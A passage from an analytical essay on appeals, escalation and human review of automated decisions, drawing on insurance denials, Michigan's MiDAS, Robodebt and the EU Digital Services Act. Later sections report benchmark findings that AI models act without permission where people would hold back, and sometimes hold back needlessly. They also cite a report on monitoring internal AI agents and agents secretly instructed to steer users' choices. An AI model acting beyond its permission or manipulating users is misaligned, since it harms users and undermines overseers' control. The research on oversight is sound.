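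One advantage of appeals over advance review is that people who know they were wronged identify themselves. Reviewing all 100,000 refusals at $12 each costs $1.2 million, or $480 per corrected error if the reviewers catch half of the 5,000 errors. If 2% of the 95,000 people who were rightly refused also appeal, the deployer hears 2,400 appeals. At $50 each, these cost $120,000, or $300 per corrected error. If the advance reviewers barely read the files and caught only 8% of the errors, they would correct no more than the appeals do, at ten times the cost.

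However, reviewers who do read the files correct 2,500 errors, compared with 400 corrected on appeal. Appeals would match that only if 62.5% of wronged people appealed. The formula also gives a correction after a year the same value as one after a day. If late correction restores only half of what people lost, the 400 successful appeals are equivalent to about 200 full corrections.

### How few people appeal

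The best recent figures come from American health insurance, though they cover all denials, whether or not software was involved. Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual cover, denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reviewed on appeal, and patients took only 4% of the upheld denials to an outside reviewer.

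The 0.3% differs from *p* because many of the denials were correct. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate bill, and few people would appeal those denials. Some providers also file a new claim instead of appealing. But some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace customers knew they had a right to an external appeal.

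Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, where insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and that insurers changed 80.7% of the decisions appealed. The rates differ widely between companies. At Kaiser, 1.6% of denials were appealed and 51% of appeals succeeded, while at Centene 95.5% of appeals succeeded.

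### What an overturn rate measures

The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed decisions that someone changes, 80.7% in this case. It excludes the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed, so it doesn't establish that about 80% of all the denials were wrong, or even that the insurers refuse far too much. The next table counts every overturned denial as wrong and every upheld one as right, and uses different guesses for the unappealed ones.

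| Unappealed denials that were wrong | All denials that were wrong | Wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 68% |
| 20% | 27% | 34% |
| 81% | 81% | 11.5% |

All three rows fit the published figures. Appeals work fairly well in the first row, but in the last they fail to help nearly nine in ten of the people they should. Even the assumption about overturned denials is generous to the patients. KFF points out that some original requests may have lacked the necessary documents. Those denials may have been right based on the documents available at the time.

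The overturn rate also depends on how readily people with weak cases appeal. In the example of 100,000 refusals, 400 of the 2,400 appeals succeed, an overturn rate of 17%. If only 0.1% of the rightly refused people appealed, there would be 595 appeals and the overturn rate would be 67%, even though the software's error rate would still be 5%.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer, is a well-known example of this confusion. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, to deny cover in breach of their insurance agreements. Their complaint, filed in November 2023, said that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and treated this as the program's error rate. It also said that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

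Those two figures are very weak evidence about the program. Out of 100,000 denials, people would appeal 200 and win 180. The other 99,800 might all be right or all be wrong, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for denials as a whole. But some patients with very strong cases may never appeal because they are very ill and have no family to help.

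The figures do suggest that an insurer can profit from denying claims even when most of those denials would be reversed on appeal. If each denial avoids a $5,000 payment, the 180 reversals cost the insurer $900,000 and the 99,800 unappealed denials save it $499 million. This incentive is a better reason for suspicion than the supposed error rate, although it doesn't show that anyone at UnitedHealth reasoned this way.

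Whether nH Predict decides anything is also disputed. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the news site STAT that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes the company telling Becker's that the tool only guides planning and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

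Documents that could settle the question are now being disclosed. On 9 March 2026 the court ordered broad disclosure about the insurer's AI-driven claims processes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In May it moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action to 14 September. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing over a late defence UnitedHealth wanted to add. Nearly three years after the case was filed, no court had decided whether the denials, which were issued to elderly patients, were wrong.

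### Michigan's fraud software

To measure how many wronged people appeal, someone has to re-examine the cases that nobody appealed. Michigan did this after its unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

The agency's software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided fraud cases without human involvement from October 2013 to August 2015. It compared what people had reported while on benefits with records from employers and other agencies. If something didn't match, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. It recorded a finding of fraud if the person gave an incriminating answer or didn't reply within ten days. The agency then demanded the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the original amount, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016).

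Many of the mismatches came from averaging wages. Employers report wages by the quarter, but people claim benefits by the week. Suppose a worker earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job. Averaged over thirteen weeks, that is about $460 a week, even for the seven weeks in which the worker truthfully reported earning nothing. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals the agency had made partway through a review of cases that staff had also handled.

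The final review covered 62,784 cases in which people had been penalised for fraud and had not appealed. Only 4,955 cases had gone through appeals. The results are in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Unappealed cases | Number | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
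| Started by the software, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 wrong findings that no appeal had touched. The state's auditor had found that judges affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them. If the other 92% of the 4,955 appealed cases were also wrong, about 4,600 wrongly accused people had appealed, against 44,000 who had not. *p* was therefore roughly 9%, close to the 10% in the invented example. (This is approximate, since the 92% includes cases that judges dismissed or sent back to the agency.)

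The final error rate for MiDAS, 85%, is a better figure than the 93% that press reports usually give. The 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had overturned 20,965 of 22,427 computer-decided cases (Associated Press, 2017). Both rates measure wrong findings of fraud, not wrong findings of debt. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat.

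Appeals failed in Michigan mainly because people didn't know they had anything to appeal. The questionnaires gave no reason why the software had flagged people, and many went to online accounts that people had stopped using. MiDAS also checked claims going back six years, so some questionnaires went to people whose benefits had already ended. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an appeal ruling that took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, most people learned of the decision only after the time for appeal had run out. The agency meanwhile took money from their wages and intercepted their tax refunds. But in a later ruling in the same case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Sutton (2023) found for two agency supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had been offered several procedures before losing any benefits.

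People who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Winning didn't always help. Blanche Jackson won an appeal against a fraud finding, but the state still said she owed $4,000, according to Michigan Public (2016). Bridge Michigan reports that Jason Doss learned of the accusation against him when his pay cheque shrank, apparently over benefits he had already defended successfully before a judge.

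By mid-2014 many of the judges' decisions mentioned the data problem, Government Technology reports, but the software kept deciding cases alone for another year. The agency later refunded more than $20.8 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people in January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began. By then some of them had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

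### Robodebt

Australia made the same averaging mistake with annual rather than quarterly income. Under the Robodebt scheme, the welfare agency took a person's annual earnings from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the system issued a debt notice. Between 2016 and 2019 the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing*.

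Unlike many people in Michigan, most recipients did get a letter. But the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that they had to explain the discrepancy or have their income averaged (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2023). Explaining it meant finding payslips that could be several years old. The agency had more power to demand records from employers, yet it left the work to people who might no longer know how to reach those employers. Some people couldn't respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

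Only 450 people took a Robodebt case to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal between July 2016 and March 2018. Of the 416 cases decided, the tribunal left 265 debts unchanged, varied 10 and set aside 141, according to Senate committee figures published in the Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018). Someone who mistook the overturn rate for an error rate would have concluded that about two-thirds of the debts were sound.

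The method itself was unlawful. The Federal Court held in 2019 that the agency could not have been satisfied that a debt based on averaging alone was correct, as InDaily's *Australians repaid $545m from Centrelink's robodebt system* (2020) reports. Some of the 265 debts may have rested on payslips or other good evidence, but those based on averaging alone had no legal basis, whatever the tribunal decided. A high overturn rate can therefore exaggerate a system's errors, but the rate can also be moderate when every decision is faulty.

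The appeals revealed the fault early. In 2017 the tribunal ruled that the calculation was unreliable and that the debts could not be enforced. The official who ran the department's appeals branch never read that ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She told the Royal Commission that nobody could read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. Because of that volume, the department needed a way to pick out the important decisions, but it had none.

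The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, whose decisions are public, but it didn't, and it carried on averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that not appealing shielded the government from the publicity the rulings would have brought. Each person who won an appeal had their debt cancelled, while the software kept sending the same notice to everyone else. In November 2019, about three years after heavy public criticism began, the government announced the end of debts based only on averaging. It later agreed to repay an estimated A$721 million.

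### What a working appeal needs

Both systems offered appeals, and both appeal bodies often reached the right answer. Whether appeals protect people therefore depends on several conditions besides the quality of the appeal body.

Notice has to reach the person. A message in an online account is enough only if the person opens it, which the deployer can check. If the person hasn't opened it after a week, the deployer should try post or phone. The deadline for appealing should run from the day the notice arrives.

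The reasons given for a decision should be specific enough for the person affected to prove them wrong. An honest claimant who is told only "We suspect fraud" has nothing specific to dispute. Thousands of people in Michigan could have found the mistake quickly if they had been told, "Your employer reported $6,000 for April to June, and we assumed you earned it evenly."

An appeal also has to take little time and cost little money. Australia's tribunal hears social security cases free of charge but charges between A$1,121 and A$3,496 in some other areas, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). In Michigan, people took time off work to attend hearings in person, only to have the case dismissed when they arrived. Carr notes that many later spent their refunds on the legal fees from their appeals. Most people with a $290 phone claim will probably not appeal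 if it takes more than pressing a button and typing two sentences.

The reviewer should be independent of the first decision. They should at least not have made it, not gain from upholding it and be able to see more than the software's conclusion. In the HealthCare.gov figures, insurers reviewed their own denials, so the 66% they upheld is weak evidence that those denials were right. An outside body is more independent but slower. Cases from Australia's welfare agency took a median of 16 weeks at the tribunal, and cases of all kinds averaged 38 weeks.

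*Suspension* means that the decision has no effect until someone has decided the appeal. Suspending a $4,000 debt for 16 weeks costs the deployer only about $60 at 5% interest, whereas collecting it at once may cause the person to lose their home. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the agency not pursue a disputed debt unless a law expressly allows it. The software has to follow the same rule. According to barnoldlaw (2022), a Senate committee heard that a woman with a brain injury kept getting demands while her case was under review. Staff eventually admitted that a computer was making the calls and that they couldn't override it.

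A bank can't suspend a fraud hold pending appeal, because the money would be gone before the appeal began, so it has to rely on a short time limit instead. An insurer can't easily suspend a refusal to pay either, because that would mean paying. Appeal is therefore a better substitute for advance review when the deployer wants to take something away than when it declines to give something.

The last condition is that *lessons* from appeals reach the system, and it has the largest effect on how many errors remain. If 10% of wronged people appeal and 80% of those win, there is one successful appeal for every 12.5 errors. A deployer that sees ten successful appeals with the same cause should expect about 125 people to have suffered from it, and can search its records for the other 115. Suppose that after the 400 successful appeals in the earlier example, it finds and corrects 70% of the remaining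 4,600 errors. That leaves 1,380 errors and lowers the error rate to about 1.4%, without anyone else having to appeal. Michigan's review found and corrected other errors in this way, but only after people had lost the money.

Organisations don't seem to learn from appeals unless they are made to. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four Australian agencies after Robodebt and found that most had no agency-wide approach to learning from appeals. It recommended quarterly reports to senior staff on themes in the tribunal's decisions, the overturn rate and settlements. Settlements matter because an agency that settles every case it expects to lose will have a low overturn rate and no embarrassing rulings. In October 2024 Australia's social services department announced that it would recalculate a different group of debts using its own reading of the law, despite a tribunal decision that cast doubt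 on its method. The department may be right about the law, but the Federal Court had said after Robodebt that the government should either follow such decisions or appeal against them.

### Article 20(6)

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, comes close to making later appeal a legal substitute for earlier human review. A platform may let software remove a post or suspend an account without a person checking first. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain, free of charge, through the platform's electronic system. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means". The smallest companies are exempt.

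Article 20 goes further than the GDPR's right to human intervention because it applies however seriously the decision affects the person. But it covers only a platform's moderation of content and accounts. A seller can use it when a marketplace removes a listing for breaking its rules, but a buyer generally cannot use it when the marketplace refuses a refund.

The Act also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, the median time they take to decide them and how often they reverse their decisions. The reversal figures need the same careful reading as the insurers' overturn rates. Suppose a platform removes 10 million posts, receives 200,000 complaints and reverses 60,000 removals. It has reversed 30% of the decisions that users contested but only 0.6% of all its removals, and no person has examined the other 9.8 million. The figures also don't show how closely anyone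 read each complaint. At three minutes each, the 200,000 complaints would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six full-time staff. A large platform can easily afford that, but three minutes may not be enough for a post in a dialect or a joke that depends on last week's news.

The article's weakness is the word "supervision", which could mean that a member of staff reads each complaint, or that one person watches a dashboard while software proposes thousands of answers. The second reading would remove most of the rule's force, since a platform could comply by using the kind of token reviewer that has caused trouble in other rules that rely on the word "solely".

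### Could an AI hear the appeal?

Running the same model again on the same file is a weak form of appeal. If the model repeats 90% of its mistakes, *s* is 10%, and the 500 justified appeals in the example correct 50 errors instead of 400. A different model would repeat fewer of them, but models trained on similar data may make some of the same mistakes. No model would have helped with Robodebt if it had been instructed to average income, because the rule itself was wrong. The tribunal could reject the rule, but a deployer is unlikely to give its own software that power.

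An AI hearing could still do some good. A language model can read the new facts an appeal brings, such as a payslip or a two-page letter, in seconds. It can hear the appeal on the evening of the refusal, in the person's own language, which should persuade more people to appeal. Suppose it raises *p* from 10% to 50% but gets only 60% of justified appeals right. It would then correct 1,500 errors, nearly four times as many as the human reviewers, even though they were right more often.

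Deployers may have to use AI for some of this work anyway because of the number of appeals. KFF expects AI tools to help patients and doctors contest denials. If those tools led 40% of wronged people and 10% of rightly refused people to appeal, the deployer in the example would face 11,500 appeals instead of 2,400. At $50 each, its bill would rise from $120,000 to $575,000, and it would probably be tempted to spend less time on each appeal.

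The sensible compromise is to let the AI grant appeals on its own and have a person hear the rest. eBay could forgive every first strike without checking anything, but where more money is at stake, the AI would need to check the new evidence, because someone whose fraudulent claim was refused can forge a payslip for the appeal as easily as for the original claim.

Article 20(6) may prevent even this, because it makes no exception for complaints that the user wins. Read literally, it requires a platform that realises within a minute that it has removed a harmless holiday photograph to involve staff before it can answer the complaint by restoring it. The platform could perhaps restore the photograph on its own initiative and treat the complaint as settled. An exception for decisions wholly in the complainant's favour would be simpler, as long as it didn't cover decisions that hurt someone else,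 such as a person who had reported the photograph because they were in it.

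## Escalation: how a case reaches a person who can change the outcome

Escalation sends a case to a person before the decision is made, whether or not the customer suspects a problem. An appeal, by contrast, can start only after someone notices that a decision has gone against them. Escalation protects people only if the system picks the right cases and the person who receives them has the time and authority to reach a different answer.

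### What sends a case to a person

Six triggers are common, and each has a blind spot.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount above a limit | Costly single mistakes | Small sums that matter a great deal to the person |
| Low confidence | Blurred documents, borderline facts | Mistakes made with high confidence |
| Missing or conflicting evidence | An absent receipt, two dates for one theft | A complete and consistent set of forged papers |
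| Unfamiliar case | A new kind of device or fraud | An odd case that closely resembles ordinary ones |
| Signs of vulnerability | A message that mentions illness or eviction | People who don't mention their situation |
| Request for a human | Facts that only the customer knows | People who don't know they can ask |

The six triggers are much better at finding cases that look difficult than cases that only look easy. A false claim for a stolen phone, for example, can get past all of them because the sum is small, the forged receipt is easy to read, the dates agree, phone thefts are common, and the claimant doesn't want to talk to anyone.

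When evidence is missing, an AI system should often ask the customer for it instead of sending the case to a reviewer. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) separates these responses in a framework for AI agents. In the paper's example, an agent rebooking a business trip asks for the meeting time if nobody has given it. The agent may reserve a fare on its own if the flight is domestic, in the same cabin and costs at most $200 more than the old one. It escalates international trips, visa risks and larger price differences. Similarly, an insurer that sent every claim without a receipt to a reviewer would be using the reviewer's time for routine requests.

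Software can also measure how much a case differs from past ones. This would flag a type of device the insurer has never covered, but probably not the unusual ten-day clause in the construction example, which used almost the same words as the common one. It can also flag too many cases. After a flood, thousands of claims may look unfamiliar on the same morning.

A wrong decision or a long wait would hurt a customer who writes from a hospital bed more than most, even though such a customer is no more likely than others to get a wrong decision. A deployer that escalates these cases should therefore put them at the front of the queue. Searching messages for certain words to identify them misses people who are too embarrassed to explain. Inferring hardship from spending records would find more of these people, but would intrude on everyone's privacy.

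Customers control only one of the triggers, the request for a human, and it is the best protection against problems the designers failed to foresee. But the deployer decides how easy the option is to find. If it sits behind four menus, a low number of requests may only mean that few people reached it. Escalation also fails if the human can't change the outcome, for example when a call-centre agent can only read out the software's answer.

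Every trigger adds work. If each of the six triggers independently flags 3% of cases, together they flag about 17% (1 − 0.97⁶).

### How confident the system has to be

For the confidence trigger, a simple formula gives the cut-off. The earlier figure of 96% for paying a $300 claim without review was one case of it. Engineers call it *Chow's rule*, after C. K. Chow, who worked it out for machines that read printed characters. Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right, *L* the loss from a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of a review by someone who is always right. Deciding automatically costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and a review costs *c*. The system should decide alone when

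(1 − *p*)*L* ≤ *c*, which is the same as *p* ≥ 1 − *c*/*L*.

With a $12 review and $600 at stake, the threshold is 1 − 12/600 = 98%.

The cost rule for money limits takes the same things into account, but it applies one average error rate to every case. Chow's rule uses an estimate for each case, so it can let a large claim through and stop a small one. A $900 claim at 99% confidence has an expected loss of $9, and the software should decide it. A $200 claim at 90% confidence has an expected loss of $20, and a reviewer should see it. A $600 limit would wrongly send the first claim to a reviewer and leave the second to the software.

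| Loss from a mistake | Confidence needed (review: $12) |
|---|---|
| $12 or less | None |
| $60 | 80% |
| $600 | 98% |
| $6,000 | 99.8% |
| $60,000 | 99.98% |

Verifying the last figure would take tens of thousands of checked cases of that size, so in practice the rule sends every very large case to a person. The rule can also account for hardship, as the fivefold weighting for a claimant short of money raises the threshold for a $600 case to 99.6%.

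Armesto and Kolb propose something similar in a more general form. In their framework, the confidence an agent needs before acting never falls as the severity of the action rises. They leave the shape of the curve open, so severity can include harm that has no price. Besides the answer, the confidence must cover whether the agent understood the task, relied on permitted evidence, followed a permitted method and had the authority to act. If each of these four conditions is 99% likely, independently of the others, all four hold only 96% of the time, which is below a 98% threshold. This is a useful correction for a system that estimates only whether its answer is right. Authority seems an odd thing to estimate, though, because a deployer can write down what the system may do. The paper is conceptual and includes no tests on data.

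Reviewers make mistakes, which lowers the confidence threshold just as it raised the money limit. If they get a share *h* of the escalated cases wrong, the threshold falls to 1 − *h* − *c*/*L*. If *h* is 10%, for example, it drops from 98% to 88%. Escalated cases are the hard ones, so *h* may well be high.

### When 99% means 93%

A system is *calibrated* if it gets 98% of cases right among those to which it gives 98% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Chow's rule fails if the system is not calibrated. Suppose a system reports 99% confidence on each of 10,000 claims, each error costs $600, and reviewing all the claims would cost $120,000. Under Chow's rule, the organisation would decide every claim automatically, because the rule relies on the reported confidence. If that figure is accurate, the system makes 100 errors, which cost $60,000. If the system is right only 93% of the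 time, it makes 700 errors, which cost $420,000, far more than reviewing every claim.

A system can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for a minority of cases. If a twentieth of the claims are in Portuguese, the system could be right on 98% of all the claims it marks as 98% certain, but on only 90% of the Portuguese ones. A perfectly calibrated system can also be useless for choosing which cases to escalate, if it gives every case 95% confidence and gets 95% of them right.

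A language model's stated confidence deserves particular suspicion. When a model writes that it is 98% sure, that number is generated text and may have no connection to how often the model has been right in the past. One alternative is to give the model the same case several times and use the agreement among its answers as the measure of confidence.

Results from October 2026 suggest that a model's consistency is a poor guide to which judgement calls it should escalate. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, five times each, in which an AI agent had to act or check with its user first. Three people judged the same scenarios. The models gave the same answer all five times in 78% of cases where the three people agreed and 81% of cases where they split two to one, so a consistent answer did not indicate an easy question. The study did not measure the models'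 stated confidence, but it asked the people to rate theirs from 1 to 5. One gave a 5 to 155 of the 156 scenarios, while another averaged 3.3, so human confidence isn't easy to use either.

A deployer can check how often claims with a given confidence score have turned out to be right. If claims marked 99% are right 93% of the time, the escalation gate should be set to treat 99% as 93%. This correction has to be based on the deployer's own cases, and it stops being reliable when the model or the mix of cases changes.

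### Models that act when they should ask

Some deployers may prefer to let the model judge when to involve a person. DelegationBench tests that ability fairly directly. Each scenario contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

Most of the scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. In the first version, the agent is about to move a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and in the second it is about to delete the image permanently. There are 48 pairs, twelve each for reversibility, stakes, scope (whether the user asked for this action or something narrower) and visibility to other people.

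Three computer science students labelled the scenarios. At least two of them agreed on 149 scenarios, choosing to act in 69, ask permission in 71, request a fact in eight and refuse in one. When the majority would have held back, the models still acted between 20% (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) and 59% (GPT-OSS-20B) of the time. They also made the opposite mistake, holding back in 19% to 29% of the scenarios where the majority would have acted.

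The models responded most strongly to scope, acting 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not asked for the action. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65. The models differed most on reversibility and stakes, the two features that matter most to a gate for claims or payments. The figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

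Agreement with the students was a poor measure of good judgement. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for certain words, such as risky-sounding ones. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs. A deployer that checked a model only by comparing its answers with staff's answers could approve something like this rule.

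Pochampally also turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models carried out with simulated tools. All ten models stopped to ask permission less often than when they were judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Several conditions changed at once, so the cause is unclear, but a model that sensibly recommends escalation in a test may not escalate much in operation.

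Results were far better with explicit instructions. Three of the models, given a written policy on when to ask, followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. All ten also noticed plainly missing facts in 600 out of 600 trials. Deployers should therefore write down their escalation triggers and enforce the simple ones, such as an amount limit, in ordinary software. The exact percentages matter less, because the scenarios concern personal assistants rather than insurers, three students are a small reference group, and newer models have already replaced several of those tested.

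### A hundred cases too many

Suppose a deployer receives 10,000 cases a day and escalates 15% of them, or 1,500. Its 20 reviewers each spend seven hours a day on cases and take six minutes per case, so together they can clear 20 × 7 × 10 = 1,400 a day. The backlog grows by 100 cases a day, and waits lengthen as they did in the insurer's queue of referred claims.

Two more reviewers at $36 an hour would solve the problem, clearing up to 140 cases a day at a cost of $504. A manager could instead lower the confidence threshold so that the 100 least doubtful cases go through automatically. The AI's confidence in those cases is just under 98%, so about 2% of them are wrong, and with $600 at stake in each, the expected loss is 100 × 0.02 × $600 = $1,200 a day. Hiring is cheaper on these figures, but wages appear in the department's budget, while much of the $1,200 may fall on customers. That makes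 it tempting to lower the threshold or raise a money limit instead.

Faster reviews are even harder to notice. Cutting each one by 24 seconds, from 6 minutes to 5.6, would balance the queue exactly. But the team would have no slack, so it would fall behind as soon as two people were ill, and the next cut would make reviews shorter still.

Suppose the reviews eventually take three minutes, and reviewers catch 50% of mistakes instead of 80%. If one escalated case in ten would go wrong without a reviewer, another 45 mistakes get through every day. These mistakes cost $27,000 a day, while the shorter reviews save $2,700 a day in staff time.

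A sudden surge in cases needing human review is harder to handle than a steady shortage of reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, describes how AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50. At that pace, people would need 100 weeks to review 5,000 flags from a single incident. Staff could presumably work faster in an emergency, as the report accepts, but perhaps not fast enough. An insurer faces the same problem after a storm or a bad software update. It can prepare by deciding which escalation triggers to relax first, so that it relaxes "unfamiliar case" before "signs of vulnerability".

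Pistillo and colleagues also measure the delay from the event to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. Deployers could do the same. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. A bank that records only how soon someone opens the file on a frozen account would miss a similar delay between opening the file and unfreezing the account.

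### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A review can be very short, as it is at Cigna, an American health insurer. Its PxDx process (for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the code for a procedure, meaning a test or treatment, with the patient's diagnosis code. If Cigna lists the procedure as medically necessary for that diagnosis, the software pays the claim. Otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign the refusal.

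In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. Refusing 300,000 claims at that rate takes 100 hours, compared with 30,000 hours if each claim got six minutes.

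Quick signatures made small claims worth refusing, which removed the protection that the cost of a proper review had given patients. According to former executives, an ordinary medical refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for many small tests without question. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the quick process. It expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. If each refusal had needed a $200 review, Cigna would have lost money on the change.

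Cigna (2023) replied that the press had misrepresented a process for speeding up payments. According to Cigna, PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna adds that the check comes after treatment, so it denies nobody care, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. Cigna says the savings go to its clients, though ProPublica noted in May 2023 that Cigna had given no evidence of how much they received. Cigna also says that PxDx only matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and Cigna (2025) repeated in court that PxDx is not an "algorithm".

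Cigna's account is partly persuasive. Paying 94% of claims automatically is a sensible use of software, and a clerk can fix a wrong code faster than a doctor can study a file. But a list of codes can decide a claim as completely as a language model can, so it doesn't matter what the system is called. Cigna also says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but it is hard to see what they could review in 1.2 seconds. An openly automatic refusal that named the mismatched code would have been more honest than a letter with a doctor's signature, though many states require a doctor to review medical refusals.

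ProPublica's main example is a case that a person needed to read. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though only a test could have shown one. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Few patients were likely to go that far, and Cigna had estimated that 5% would appeal a PxDx refusal.

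Patients sued in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. At that stage, a court must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. On that assumption, the court reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the software. According to Courthouse News, Judge Dale Drozd also wrote that a process in which a medical director "pushes the button" conflicts with the plain language of the health plan.

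The ruling shows how hard it is for patients to find out what happened to their claims. Three plaintiffs could not pursue their complaints about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had refused their claims another way, and they had no evidence to rebut it. Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when the parties asked for a timetable that runs well into 2027 in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors really reviewed the claims.

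### Agreeing with the draft

Even reviewers with plenty of time may agree with the software too readily. The risk is greatest in draft-and-sign review, where reviewers start from a finished answer, as the American Arbitration Association's arbitrators do.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are missing errors. If 5% of a system's drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves the other 95%. But a deployer that knows the error rate can calculate the largest share of errors its reviewers could be catching. If they approve 99% of those drafts, they catch at most one error in five, because five drafts in a hundred are wrong and they change only one.

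Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. Judging the agents' influence requires knowing how often the participants would have picked that option without an agent. The agents changed a great many choices if that figure is 50%, but few if it is 80%. Someone taking advice from their own agent is also in a different position from an employee whose job is to check a draft.

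A deployer can test how much the software's draft decisions influence its own reviewers. It takes a set of claims that the software recommends refusing, and gives half of the reviewers the file and the draft decision and the other half only the file. If the first group refuses 90% of the claims and the second refuses 70%, the draft raised the refusal rate by 20 percentage points. The experiment can't show which group was right, because a good draft can also raise the rate by correcting reviewers' mistakes.

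### Planting mistakes

Testing with cases whose answer is already known avoids this difficulty. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberately flawed work among the real work and counting how much of it gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. For the most important decisions, they would plant flawed proposals and count how many the staff override. Their proposal is for AI companies, but American regulators already require comparable tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

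The deployer with 1,400 reviews a day could make one in every fifty a test, using an invented claim with a wrong draft. This would produce 28 tests a day, or 560 in 20 working days, and take 2% of the reviewers' time. If the reviewers correct 420 of the 560 drafts, their catch rate is 75%, give or take about four percentage points. Each reviewer sees only 28 of the invented claims, so an individual score of 75% could plausibly reflect a true rate from about 60% to 90%. The team's result is precise enough to judge its performance, but individual scores are too imprecise to use for deciding bonuses.

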